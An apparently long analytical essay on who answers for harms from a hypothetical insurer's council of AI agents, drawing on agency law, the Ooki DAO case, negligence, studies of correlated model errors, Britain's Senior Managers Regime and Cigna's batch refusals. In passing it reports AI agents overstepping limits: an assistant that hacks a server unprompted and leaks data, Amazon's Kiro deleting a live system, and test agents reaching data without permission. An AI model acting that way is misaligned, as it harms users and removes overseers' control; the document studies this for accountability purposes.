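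In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues from the Munich and Air Canada cases that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If a company would be responsible for a human writer's mistakes, it should be responsible for an AI's. Otherwise the law would reward firms for replacing people with software, which would both cost less and let them avoid blame. The insurer, for example, would have been responsible for its doctors' refusals, so excusing it for the council's would give it an incentive to dismiss the doctors.

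### "If someone tells a tool to do something"

American officials have been moving in the same direction. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency. He spoke at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents under test got into corporate or government data without permission. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports that he said he would resist descriptions of agents that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own". He said companies had sometimes described their systems as beyond human control, but later reviews of the records had shown the systems carrying out instructions. He saw no reason to ask what to do about a tool that does what someone tells it to do.

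These conference remarks are not binding, but they suggest how the FTC under Ferguson would respond to the claim that the council made the decision. His argument is strongest when someone gave an instruction, so it would work well against managers who had asked for a council that refuses more often. It is weaker when an agent chooses a harmful way to reach an innocent goal. The Business Times describes a scenario from a Singapore working group in which a user tells her assistant to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the assistant hacks it without being told to and leaks other people's information.

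In that case, the firm's responsibility has to rest on something other than the instruction, such as its decision to give the agent that much access. The same goes for a council that wrongly refuses a treatment. Its managers asked only for accurate decisions, but they chose to let the council's decisions take effect without a check.

American law may also reach the firms that supply such systems. Mondaq's survey describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose AI screens candidates for employers, on the theory that the company could be liable as the employers' agent. If that theory succeeds, the firm that built the insurer's council might also have to answer for the council's refusals. A California law, AB 316, also bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused a harm autonomously.

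### Ooki DAO

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a harmful vote among AI agents. The nearest precedent is a case about a group of people who voted through software. The group's founders hoped that voting this way would protect it from the law.

From 2019, the company bZeroX ran an online platform where users could borrow money to bet on cryptocurrency prices. American law required such a platform to register, and bZeroX hadn't. In August 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, transferred control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group with no central management whose members govern shared software by voting with digital tokens. The platform carried on exactly as before. According to the CFTC (2022), the US regulator of futures trading, the founders told their community that the change would make operations "enforcement-proof".

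The DAO did not protect bZeroX's founders, Bean and Kistner, from liability. On 22 September 2022 the CFTC announced a settlement that required the company and both founders to pay a $250,000 penalty. The founders were liable for what they did while they controlled the company, and also for the DAO's later violations, because they remained active members. On the same day the agency sued the DAO itself, by then renamed Ooki DAO.

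Because the DAO never appeared in court, the US District Court for the Northern District of California took the agency's factual claims as true in its *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023). The court held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group of people with a common purpose but no formal company, and that the law on futures trading applied to it like any other "person". The judge imposed a penalty of $214,514 for each of three violations, $643,542 in all, and ordered an end to the trading and the removal of the website. He also noted that the founders had moved control to the DAO "apparently for the express purpose of avoiding regulation", and counted this as a reason to expect further violations.

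The attempt to avoid liability through a vote failed twice, once for the people who set it up and once for the group that voted. *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, from Blockworks, explains that the judgment imposing the second penalty made no member personally liable. The DAO did have a treasury that collected fees from users, so there was money to pursue, but the insurer's council has no treasury.

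The CFTC's theory of membership was also controversial. The agency counted anyone who had voted with their tokens as a member, and under the state law it relied on, a member of a profit-seeking association can be personally liable for the association's debts. Commissioner Summer Mersinger objected in her *Dissenting Statement* (2022) that a token holder who voted once, on something unrelated to the violations, would become liable for everything the DAO does wrong, while one who didn't vote would not. This would discourage people from voting even for proposals to obey the law. The court didn't clearly settle the matter, and Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* reads the ruling as hinting that merely holding a token might be enough to make someone a member.

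Mersinger wanted to hold the founders liable too, but for helping the DAO break the law. They had set it up to run a platform they knew all about, and had gone on promoting it. Her approach bases liability on what someone knew and did when handing over control, which is also what matters about the insurer's managers. But it doesn't fit their case neatly, because helping someone break the law requires a legal person who can break it, and nine language models aren't one. Another clause of the statute she cites fits better. It covers anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be illegal if they did it themselves.

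The main difference between Ooki DAO and an AI council is that Ooki DAO's voters were people, who could join an association, own its tokens and owe its debts, so a court could treat the group as a defendant. A council with no people in it is software that belongs to somebody, and there is no association to sue.

The precedent may fit GenLayer's network better than it fits the insurer, because the AI models that vote there may belong to many separate operators. A court that followed the CFTC's theory might treat the operators as an association and hold them jointly liable. Mersinger's complaint would then be even stronger, because an operator whose model voted against the harmful judgment might still be liable for it.

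## Does using a council show that a firm took care?

Even if the insurer has to answer for its council's refusals, it can argue that it was careful because it paid for nine models when it could have let one decide. Several reviewers catch mistakes that one would miss, which is why hospitals offer second opinions and appeal courts sit in panels. This argument is probably the best defence a council gives a firm, but its strength depends mostly on how often the agents make the same mistake.

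### What would a patient have to prove?

A patient who thinks the insurer was careless could sue for negligence. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, lists what such a claim generally requires. For a wrongly refused treatment, the patient would have to show four things:

- *Duty*: the insurer had to take reasonable care not to harm her.
- *Breach*: it failed to take reasonable precautions.
- *Injury*: she suffered a harm that the law recognises, such as a worse illness.
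- *Causation*: the insurer's failure caused that harm.

The council matters mainly to breach. The law compares the insurer with a reasonably careful firm in the same position, and careful firms still make mistakes, so a wrong refusal doesn't prove negligence by itself. (Under strict liability, care would be no defence.)

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the comparison as a formula in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. A firm is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than P × L, where P is the probability of harm without the precaution and L is the size of the loss. Courts treat this as a guide and seldom have real numbers to put in it, but it shows what the insurer needs to establish. Suppose a doctor charges $50 to check a refusal, and a wrong refusal costs the patient $5,000 on average. If the doctor would catch every mistake, skipping the check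 is careless when more than 1 percent of refusals are wrong.

### How much safer are nine agents than one?

Suppose each agent errs in 10 percent of cases, independently of the others. A panel of three errs if exactly two of its agents err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The layered council errs if at least two of its three panels err:

3 × 0.028² × 0.972 + 0.028³ ≈ 0.0023

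A flat vote gives the wrong answer only if at least five of the nine agents err. There are 126 ways to pick five agents, so the probability that exactly five err is 126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.00083. The probability that six or more err is about 0.00006, for a total of about 0.0009.

Now suppose that all nine agents err together in 5 percent of cases, perhaps because they all misread the same kind of doctor's note. If each agent's overall error rate is still 10 percent, it must err in about 5.26 percent of the remaining cases, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 ≈ 0.10. Putting 0.0526 through the same steps gives 0.0080 for a panel and 0.00019 for the layered council. The council's overall error rate is then

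0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00019 ≈ 0.0502

| | Independent errors | All nine err together in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 10% |
| Layered council | 0.23% | 5.02% |
| Flat vote of nine | 0.09% | 5.00% |

Compared with a single agent, the independent council makes about one forty-third as many mistakes, and the council with a shared weakness makes half as many. Almost all of the second council's mistakes come from the shared weakness, and adding more agents would not fix them.

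If the same rates hold among refusals, this difference could decide the negligence claim. If the agents' errors are independent, the layered council's refusals cost patients about $12 each on average, so the insurer can reasonably decide not to pay $50 for the doctor. If the agents have the shared weakness, the refusals cost patients about $250 each, and leaving the doctor out looks careless. The insurer's defence therefore depends on its agents' errors being independent, which it may never have checked.

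A shared weakness also makes unanimity misleading. In the second scenario, about one unanimous verdict in thirteen is wrong, compared with about one split verdict in two thousand, because the agents' separate mistakes rarely add up to a majority. An insurer that sent only the split votes to a doctor would have her check the verdicts that are less likely to be wrong.

The table also shows that when errors are independent, the layered council errs about two and a half times as often as the flat vote. Kao and Couzin (2019), in *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, studied the same structure in a model of fish schools and bird flocks. When subgroups vote first, the minority votes within each subgroup don't count in the final vote. Accuracy was usually lowest when the number of subgroups was close to the square root of the number of voters,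 which for nine voters means three panels of three. Layers can help when members rely on the same misleading cue, because layering makes a large group decide more like a small one, but an insurer would need evidence that its agents rely on such a cue.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

The 5 percent shared failure is an assumption, but recent measurements suggest it is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

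An insurer's agents have only two possible answers, so two that are both wrong always agree. The important question is how often they are wrong on the same files. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on the task of picking the better of two responses to a prompt. When one model erred, another erred on the same item 64 percent of the time, 7.7 times its usual rate. For a group of six leading models, the figure was 54 percent. The equivalent figure in the scenario with the shared 5 percent failure is 53 percent, so the scenario is about as pessimistic as the measurements.

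The correlation between the three models' errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. Hossain and colleagues calculate the equivalent number of independent judges as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation. Nine agents with that correlation would carry about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) similarly found that when small models estimated quantities, thirty answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. These figures don't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

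The work closest to the insurer's case is by Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to approve or reject such things as factual claims and computer programs. They also derived the error rate of an infinitely large majority vote:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

Here *p* is each agent's accuracy, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine the agents' votes. Open-weight models from different families had an average ρ of about 0.6. For agents that are right 90 percent of the time, the formula then gives Φ(−1.28 / 0.775) ≈ 0.049, so the insurer's error rate would not fall below about 4.9 percent however many agents it added.

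Running nine copies of one model would be worse. Li and Hai found that repeated samples from the same model were nearly identical, and that a vote among three of them barely improved results. Buying from different vendors helps less than one might expect, though. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated across companies as within one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests that this is because vendors train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks.

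In medicine, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real patient cases, mostly in orthopaedics. All seven failed the same 11 cases, and on one hip X-ray they all missed the same second fracture. Many of these shared failures would be expected by chance, because doctors had picked cases they expected AI to fail, and systems that each fail most of a test will often fail the same cases. Pairs of systems agreed on 74 percent of the pass-or-fail results, compared with the 67 percent expected if their failures were independent. Larger studies provide stronger evidence of shared errors.

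Errors can also be far less correlated in some subjects. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found that four models from different developers never all gave the same wrong answer in two sets of competition mathematics problems, but did on 3 percent of graduate-level science questions. Liu's explanation is that wrong answers to a mathematics problem vary, while votes gather on the right one. That can't help an insurer whose agents only approve or refuse, because agents that are wrong about a claim all give the same answer.

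### Does a council beat one good model?

A reasonable insurer would compare its council with the best single model it could have used. Some results clearly favour the council. In *Collaborative intelligence in AI* (Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues, 2025), five copies of GPT-4 discussed questions from the American medical licensing exams until they agreed. They got between 93 and 97 percent right on the three stages, more than single copies did, and discussion corrected 53 percent of the answers that an initial majority had got wrong. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a weaker model leaves more mistakes for discussion to correct.

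With newer models the gains are mostly smaller, and sometimes negative:

| Test | Best or average single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, 12 models | 88.3% (best) | 88.0% |
| Colombian law, 15 models | 90.5% (best) | 84.3% |
| Choosing the better response, 3 leading models | about 92% (average) | 93.3% |
| Choosing the safer response, same 3 models | 71% (average) | 68.0% |
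| Checking factual claims, 5 readings by one model | 62% (one reading) | 65% |

The medical result comes from *From Small to Large* (2026), where polling all twelve models cost 10.2 times as much as using the best one. Even the best committee of four, picked with hindsight, scored only 1.1 points above that model. The legal result comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026). At least one of the fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one. The next two rows are from Hossain and colleagues. The last is from *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), which asked one model five times with the evidence in a different order each time.

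The legal comparison is somewhat unfair to councils because its weakest model scored 58 percent, and a sensible firm would not give that model the same vote as one that scored 90. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) shows how much the membership matters. Four leading models that deliberated about whether chains of reasoning were sound scored 8 points above the best of the four. When GPT-5.4, a much stronger judge, joined them, the group did at most about a point better than GPT-5.4 alone. So a council seems most useful when its members are about equally good and err on different cases, and least useful when one model is clearly ahead.

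Discussion adds less than people might expect. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that debate among small models beat a single answer, but did no better than a majority vote over nine separate answers on the same computing budget. In *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), extra rounds of discussion before a vote slightly lowered accuracy. But having agents check one another's work can still help on longer tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that designs with such checks cut errors by 22.7 percent on average, while agents that worked separately corrected none.

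### What should the insurer have to show?

Councils help in some settings and not in others, so the number of agents is weak evidence of care. The insurer should have to show what effect its council has on the kind of files it handles.

It would need a sample of old requests for which doctors have established the right answer. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted examples to estimate how often judges err together. Two hundred files might be enough to compare the council with a single model. If the council halves a 10 percent error rate, the single model should get about 20 files wrong and the council about 10. Since both read the same files, luck would rarely explain such a gap. At $50 a file, the test costs $10,000. An insurer that wants to rely on the 0.23 percent figure needs a larger test, because its council would have to get about 1,300 files right in a row to support that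 figure with 95 percent confidence.

The insurer should also justify its voting rule. A simple majority makes sense if a wrong refusal is about as bad as a wrong approval, but few patients would agree that it is. Li and Hai found that setting the threshold according to how bad each kind of mistake was, and how the models' errors were related, reduced losses by about 16 percent compared with majority voting. Most of the reduction came from accounting for how bad each mistake was alone. An insurer that never considered requiring seven or eight votes for a refusal has skipped a precaution whose only significant cost is the extra treatments it would pay for.

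Good results before launch aren't enough to show care if the insurer later learns of a problem. When patients keep winning appeals over the same treatment, a careful firm would send those refusals to a doctor until it had found the cause. Adding a tenth agent would do little if the first nine share the weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring the agents' independence again whenever a model changes, and developers may update models that the insurer only rents. The insurer would also need records to prove it did any of this.

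### Should an untested council count against the firm?

There is a reasonable argument that courts shouldn't treat a firm more harshly for using an untested council than for using a single untested model. Nine untested agents may well be safer than one, and penalising only the council would encourage firms to rely on a single model. A patient who was refused treatment would also have to prove causation. If a careful test would have found nothing wrong, or if a competent doctor would also have refused the treatment, the failure to test didn't harm her.

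Firms should be expected to do the same testing on any system that makes binding decisions, whether it has one agent or nine. This answers the argument about incentives. Otherwise a firm would be better off not testing, since a bad result is evidence that it knew of the danger. Thompson's view that negligent ignorance is no excuse seems right here. By late 2026, plenty of published evidence showed that models share errors, so an insurer that assumed its agents were independent should have known better.

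An untested council should count most heavily against a firm that used it to replace another safeguard. The insurer removed its doctors' review, and it can defend that decision only if the council catches enough of the mistakes the doctors would have caught. It also can't claim that testing was impractical, because its managers ran several sets of models on old files before launch. They measured how often each set refused, but not how often it was right.

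## Does naming an accountable person solve the problem?

Someone should answer for the insurer's failure to check its council's accuracy, but people are unlikely to volunteer after a scandal. The insurer could instead name a person before the council starts work. That person would have to explain the council's decisions to patients and regulators, and face consequences if the explanation is poor. This takes almost no effort, and a regulator would know whom to call. But because the insurer chooses the person, it can pick someone who had no say in how the council works.

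### Why choose the person in advance?

Business leaders disagree about who should answer for an AI system's mistakes. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports a survey of more than 1,000 of them by Wharton School researchers. About a quarter chose the employee using the system, and similar shares chose that employee's manager and the firm's risk team. About a tenth chose the vendor, and about as many were unsure. If the insurer's leaders are split like this, each of them can sincerely blame a colleague.

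Many firms haven't decided beforehand who is accountable either. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* cites a 2025 Wharton report in which a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI. In another survey that year, a third of 2,025 office workers in the US and the UK didn't know whom to contact about an AI problem.

In September 2026, the business journal MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG asked a panel of experts to react to the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles reports that 21 of the 29 who responded (72 percent) agreed. Five disagreed and three were neutral. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company Instalily.ai, said that calling an agent an autonomous decision maker permits "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Among the dissenters, Tshilidzi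 Marwala of United Nations University thought governance could treat agents as autonomous without failing, and Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo would allow it where little is at stake.

The article that presented these answers advises firms to name a human accountable for every decision, because courts and regulators need someone to hold responsible. It also advises them to govern the whole system rather than the agent, so that responsibility reaches the developers, the deployer and whoever decided what the system would be used for. SmarterArticles points out that these recommendations are in tension, since naming someone is much easier than governing a system well, and a firm may stop once it has named someone.

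Whether naming an accountable person helps depends on what that person is accountable for. If the insurer's council refuses 2,000 requests a day, nobody can answer for each refusal as though she had made it herself, so a person named for each one would mostly just be signing it. But one person can answer for the choice of models, the voting rule and the lack of a doctor's review, which together shape all 2,000 refusals. Making someone accountable for the system in this way is a means of governing it.

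The panel's votes show what experts believe, but they don't establish whether naming an accountable person reduces harm. It helps to look at places that have tried it.

### Singapore's framework

In January 2026, Singapore's government launched guidance, written by its media and technology regulator, IMDA, for firms that use AI agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. Its premise is that the organisations deploying agents, and the people overseeing them, remain accountable for what the agents do.

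IMDA then divides the work. Board members and executives set the goals, the permitted uses and the limits on the agents' access to data. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Security staff look for weaknesses. Employees who use the output must attend training, follow the rules and report problems. Under this division, the insurer's leaders are responsible for the choice to let votes bind patients, and the front-line worker's duties are small.

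One of IMDA's examples comes closer to naming a single accountable person. PwC Singapore, an accounting and consulting firm, uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the use is appropriate and remains accountable for making sure people oversee it properly. Other staff build the system, assess its risks and approve each draft.

Elsewhere the guidance is looser. IMDA wants every agent's identity tied to someone or something accountable for it, but this may be a human user, a department or a supervising agent. An insurer could therefore comply by tying its nine agents to the software that counts their votes. Naming a department isn't much better, because a patient told that "Claims Operations" is accountable still doesn't know who could change anything.

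### A British precedent

Some experts doubt that AI agents need a new kind of management. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* reports that in 2025, 69 percent of the same panel thought holding agents accountable required new approaches, while 25 percent disagreed. The minority worried that treating AI as exceptional would distract from holding people accountable. Britain's rules for banks and insurers give that view some support, since they address almost the same excuse and long predate AI councils.

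In 2013, a parliamentary commission on the banking crisis concluded that top bankers had dodged accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and insurers since 2018. Two regulators enforce it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees the treatment of customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers.

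A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to one of its most senior roles. Each senior manager has a *statement of responsibilities*, which sets out the parts of the business she answers for. Banks and larger insurers must also keep a map of who is responsible for what, so that no activity is left without a responsible manager.

A statement of responsibilities doesn't make a manager liable for everything that goes wrong in her area. To penalise her under the regime's main duty, a regulator must prove that:

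1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. she was responsible at the time for the activity in which this happened; and
3. she didn't take the steps that one could reasonably expect of someone in her position to prevent the breach or stop it.

Parliament had first passed a harsher version that would have required the manager to prove she had taken reasonable steps. Before that version took effect, Parliament shifted the burden of proof to the regulators.

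Saying "the council decided" doesn't answer any of these points. Suppose the insurer is British and its statement of responsibilities makes one executive responsible for handling claims. British insurers must handle claims fairly and must not reject them unreasonably, so a run of bad refusals could put the firm in breach. The regulator would then ask what the executive did, including whether she tested the council against files with known answers and looked into successful appeals. She has a good defence if she did both and responded sensibly to what she found, even though some patients suffered, but probably not if she can show only that nine models voted.

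The test also has a weakness, because it applies only when the firm has breached a rule. It can't hold a named manager accountable for harmful decisions that break no rule.

### How often have regulators used it?

UK regulators haven't used the Senior Managers Regime much. The first prominent case concerned Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter to the bank. In 2018 the regulators fined him £642,430. The fine was for his own behaviour, so the case is little evidence of how a manager would answer for a system.

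The case of Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, is far more relevant. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform, and many customers couldn't get at their money. A supplier that relied on many subcontractors had built the platform and was running it. The PRA found that Abarca hadn't made sure TSB got enough assurance that the supplier was ready. In April 2023 it fined him £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps, under a conduct rule that resembles the main test.

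Abarca had a supplier's assurance that its system would work, which is roughly what the insurer's executive would have if she relied on the council's developer. The PRA expected him to check that assurance. The regulators had also fined TSB itself £48.65 million, about 600 times Abarca's fine, so naming a manager didn't let the bank escape punishment. FCA rules forbid firms to pay their managers' regulatory fines, so managers still have a personal reason to be careful.

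Abarca's fine came seven years after the regime began, and it seems to have been the first for a senior manager's failure to take reasonable steps over how a business ran. Such penalties may be rare because managers behave better once their names are on a document, or because these cases are hard to win. The enforcement record doesn't show which explanation is right. When the PRA surveyed firms for an evaluation in 2020, about 95 percent reported a positive effect on individual behaviour, but firms have little reason to tell their own regulator otherwise. At a minimum, the regime forces a firm to decide who is in charge of something before it fails, and a regulator can ask to see that decision.

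In 2022 the two regulators asked whether AI needed a dedicated senior manager. Most respondents thought the existing arrangements were enough. That seems right for the insurer's council, because the head of claims is already responsible for refusals. Appointing a separate "head of AI" might even help the head of claims avoid that responsibility.

### How the named person becomes a crumple zone

The people named under the British regime are at the top of the firm. Without such a rule, a firm can name whoever works most closely with the machine, and the title then makes it easier to blame the people Elish describes, who had little control.

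An outage at Amazon shows how this can happen even when the engineer involved is highly skilled. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a defect in a tool that shows cloud customers their costs. Instead, it deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Medsker and Virmani (2026) write in *The accountability vacuum* that Amazon blamed "user error" because the engineer's permissions were broader than they should have been. Amazon required two people to approve such changes by human engineers, but it had never extended the rule to agents.

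Medsker and Virmani conclude that the engineer took the blame for an outage no human could have prevented. This is slightly overstated, since narrower permissions would have prevented it. But whoever decided how Amazon grants permissions, and whoever left agents out of the approval rule, had at least as much to do with the outage as the engineer.

The best evidence on what it's like to answer for what an AI system does comes from *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026). The researchers interviewed 16 American workers at their workplaces for about an hour and a half each. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management, and all had used an AI system at work for at least three months. The researchers asked who made the important decision in each workplace and who had to explain it, and found three arrangements.

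In medicine, the system was an *assistant* that suggested diagnoses or flagged possible problems on scans, and the doctors made the final decision. In management, it was closer to a *manager*, and the workers were expected to follow its schedules and recommendations. In finance, it was an *arbiter* that approved or refused loans, and the bankers passed on its decisions.

Lee and colleagues call the bankers "explainers-of-record". One said that when customers want to know why the system turned them down, "they're asking me", not the system. Another had two customers who were friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only tell them that he didn't know why and was sorry. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical bills or a natural disaster. They thought the system had missed this context, but they had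 little opportunity to add it.

The insurer's front-line worker is in the same position as the bankers. Naming her as the accountable person would make official the blame she already takes, without giving her any more power. The bankers wanted to know which facts had led to a refusal and what a customer could change to get a different answer. A council that gave the grounds for its refusals and a way to send unusual cases to a doctor would help the worker far more than the appointment would.

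The study included only sixteen people, too few to show how common any of this is. Almost all the arbiters were in finance and all the assistants in healthcare, so some of the differences may come from the industries rather than the position of the AI. The researchers didn't interview the executives who bought the systems or the customers who received the decisions. The interviews are good evidence of the burden of explaining decisions, but they don't measure how often firms punish workers for what a system did.

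A larger field study had similar results. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić followed workers in banking, recruitment and biotechnology over several years and wrote about them in Harvard Business Review in July 2026. According to SmarterArticles, they found that employers expect workers to defend decisions that an AI made. Some workers could keep learning from the people they explained decisions to, but for those who couldn't, the duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer. This is worrying if a named person is meant to act as a check, because someone who spends all day defending a council's refusals may gradually stop questioning them.

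### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Firms can also name well-qualified people and then give them almost no time. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American insurer Cigna used a computer system to check certain claims. The system compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna would pay for. If they didn't match, it sent the claim to a company doctor to refuse. The doctors signed these refusals in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

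At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, the work of about 70 full-time doctors over the two months. The firm avoided paying for that work, while its letters to patients still carried a doctor's name.

Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine claims and that nobody went without care, because the patients had already been treated. Patients could still be left with the bill, and the company had expected only about 5 percent of them to appeal. A congressional committee and state regulators began asking questions, and patients in California sued in July 2023. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the lawsuit and let the rest proceed.

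A firm could easily attach the same arrangement to a council, although this case involved no vote and did not require modern AI. If the insurer's medical director had to click "approve" on every refusal, the insurer could truthfully claim that a licensed doctor had signed each one. Medsker and Virmani argue that required human review often works this way, giving the firm both a legal defence and someone to blame. In their view, real oversight requires enough information and time to judge the proposed action, and a power to refuse that the software enforces.

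California has since passed SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025 and covers health insurers that use AI or other software to review treatments. The software may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The insurer's binding votes would therefore be illegal in California in disputes about medical necessity.

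SB 1120 is better than a rule that only requires a human signature, because it also sets out what the human has to consider. A doctor can't consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, but the law sets no minimum time, so a regulator would have to find out what doctors actually do. State insurance law also generally doesn't apply to employers that pay for their workers' care out of their own funds, as many large American employers do.

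IMDA suggests detecting empty reviews by tracking how often reviewers overrule the agents and how long they take. Either measure would have exposed Cigna's arrangement. The rate of overruling is harder to interpret, because a reviewer may rarely object simply because the council is good, so it helps to know how often the council is wrong. If 5 percent of refusals are mistaken and a doctor overturns one refusal in a thousand, she is catching at most 2 percent of the mistakes. The insurer could also include among her cases some old files on which doctors agree that a refusal would be wrong, and see whether she objects.

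Which choice takes more effort also matters. A recruitment director in Lee and colleagues' study said that departing from his firm's AI recommendations "feels like the decision that needs defending." IMDA proposes that reviewers write a justification before either approving or rejecting a high-risk action. In the insurer's case, it would be better to require reasons only for confirming a refusal, so that denying care takes the doctor more effort than granting it with a click.

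### Who should answer for the insurer's council?

These cases suggest four conditions for naming someone fairly:

- *Seniority*: the person helped to decide how the council works, or can now reopen that decision. The bankers who had to explain the loan system's refusals had no such standing.
- *Power*: she can suspend the council, change its rules or replace its models without asking the people who profit from it. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, the software executive Donna Wilczek puts the principle well: accountability follows ownership of the process, "not proximity to the mistake."
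- *Time and information*: she knows how often the council errs and has the hours to do something about it. Cigna's doctors had the authority to say no and about a second in which to use it.
- *Shared liability*: the firm still pays for the harm. Otherwise it can buy protection cheaply. If wrong refusals save the insurer $5 million and the worst outcome is a $100,000 fine for one executive, naming her is a bargain.

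The claims worker who phones the patient meets none of the first three. She didn't choose the council, can't stop it and sees only its verdict. The insurer shouldn't name her as the accountable person. It would also be sensible for the insurer to promise in writing not to discipline her for the council's decisions, much as British law protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how an automated vehicle drives itself. She should still answer for what she does control, such as whether she gives the patient accurate information about appeals.

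The medical director is a harder case. He can tell a good refusal from a bad one, and California requires someone with a licence like his to decide. But suppose he must review all 2,000 refusals a day and each takes ten minutes. That is about 333 hours of work, which would take 48 doctors working seven hours each. If the insurer gives him two, he can't do the job honestly, and naming him would repeat what happened at Cigna. If it gives him 48, or cuts the number of refusals until his staff can read them, he can fairly answer for the quality of the medical reviews. He still shouldn't answer for the voting rule unless he can change it. A doctor who has neither the staff nor the power should say so in writing and refuse the appointment, though financial pressure might understandably stop him.

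The executive who approved the council is the right person to answer for the system. She accepted the models that refused most often, made the panels' votes binding on patients and removed the doctors' review, and she can reverse all of it. She is responsible for these decisions even if she isn't an engineer and can't see inside the models her firm rents. IMDA advises firms to demand information and logging from their suppliers, and to restrict what an agent does when a supplier won't provide them. If she couldn't get an error rate from the developer, she could have paid for a test or kept the doctors' review.

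A board that appoints an accountable executive may escape blame, much as the delegators did in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment. If the executive asked for money to test the council and the board refused, the board is responsible too. The British test partly allows for this, because what can reasonably be expected of a manager depends on her position and on what she could do. A regulator should therefore ask her what she requested as well as what she did, and then ask the same questions of whoever refused her.

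She may also have left by the time the harm comes to light. Under the British rules, accountability depends on who was responsible when the breach occurred, so she can still be held to account after resigning. The rules also require firms to take reasonable steps to brief a new senior manager on the job, and the insurer should likewise brief her successor on the council. If the successor learns in her first week that nobody has ever measured the error rate and leaves the council running, she can fairly be held responsible for the next month's refusals, though not for the past year's.

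## What can a record of the votes prove?

The executive who answers for the insurer's council will struggle to show that she took reasonable steps unless somebody recorded them. A patient who disputes a refusal needs records too, because nine agents can vote in seconds with nobody watching. A *vote log* is a stored record of what each agent saw, how it voted and how the software combined the votes. CSIRO expects people to use such logs to trace an outcome back to the agents that chose it. That is reasonable for the votes themselves, but it is much harder to tell from a log why an agent voted as it did. A log that covers only the agents also leaves out the people who set them up.

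### What should the log contain?

A firm can keep enough data to replay a decision and still not have enough to judge it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* makes this distinction and proposes a format for decision records that also covers the context of the decision, its quality and any human override. For the insurer's council, a useful log would have six fields:

| Field | What the insurer should store | What it helps to establish |
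|---|---|---|
| Case inputs | The patient's file exactly as the agents received it, and anything they looked up | Whether the agents had the facts |
| Models and instructions | The exact version of each model, its full instructions and its settings | Whether someone steered the agents towards refusal |
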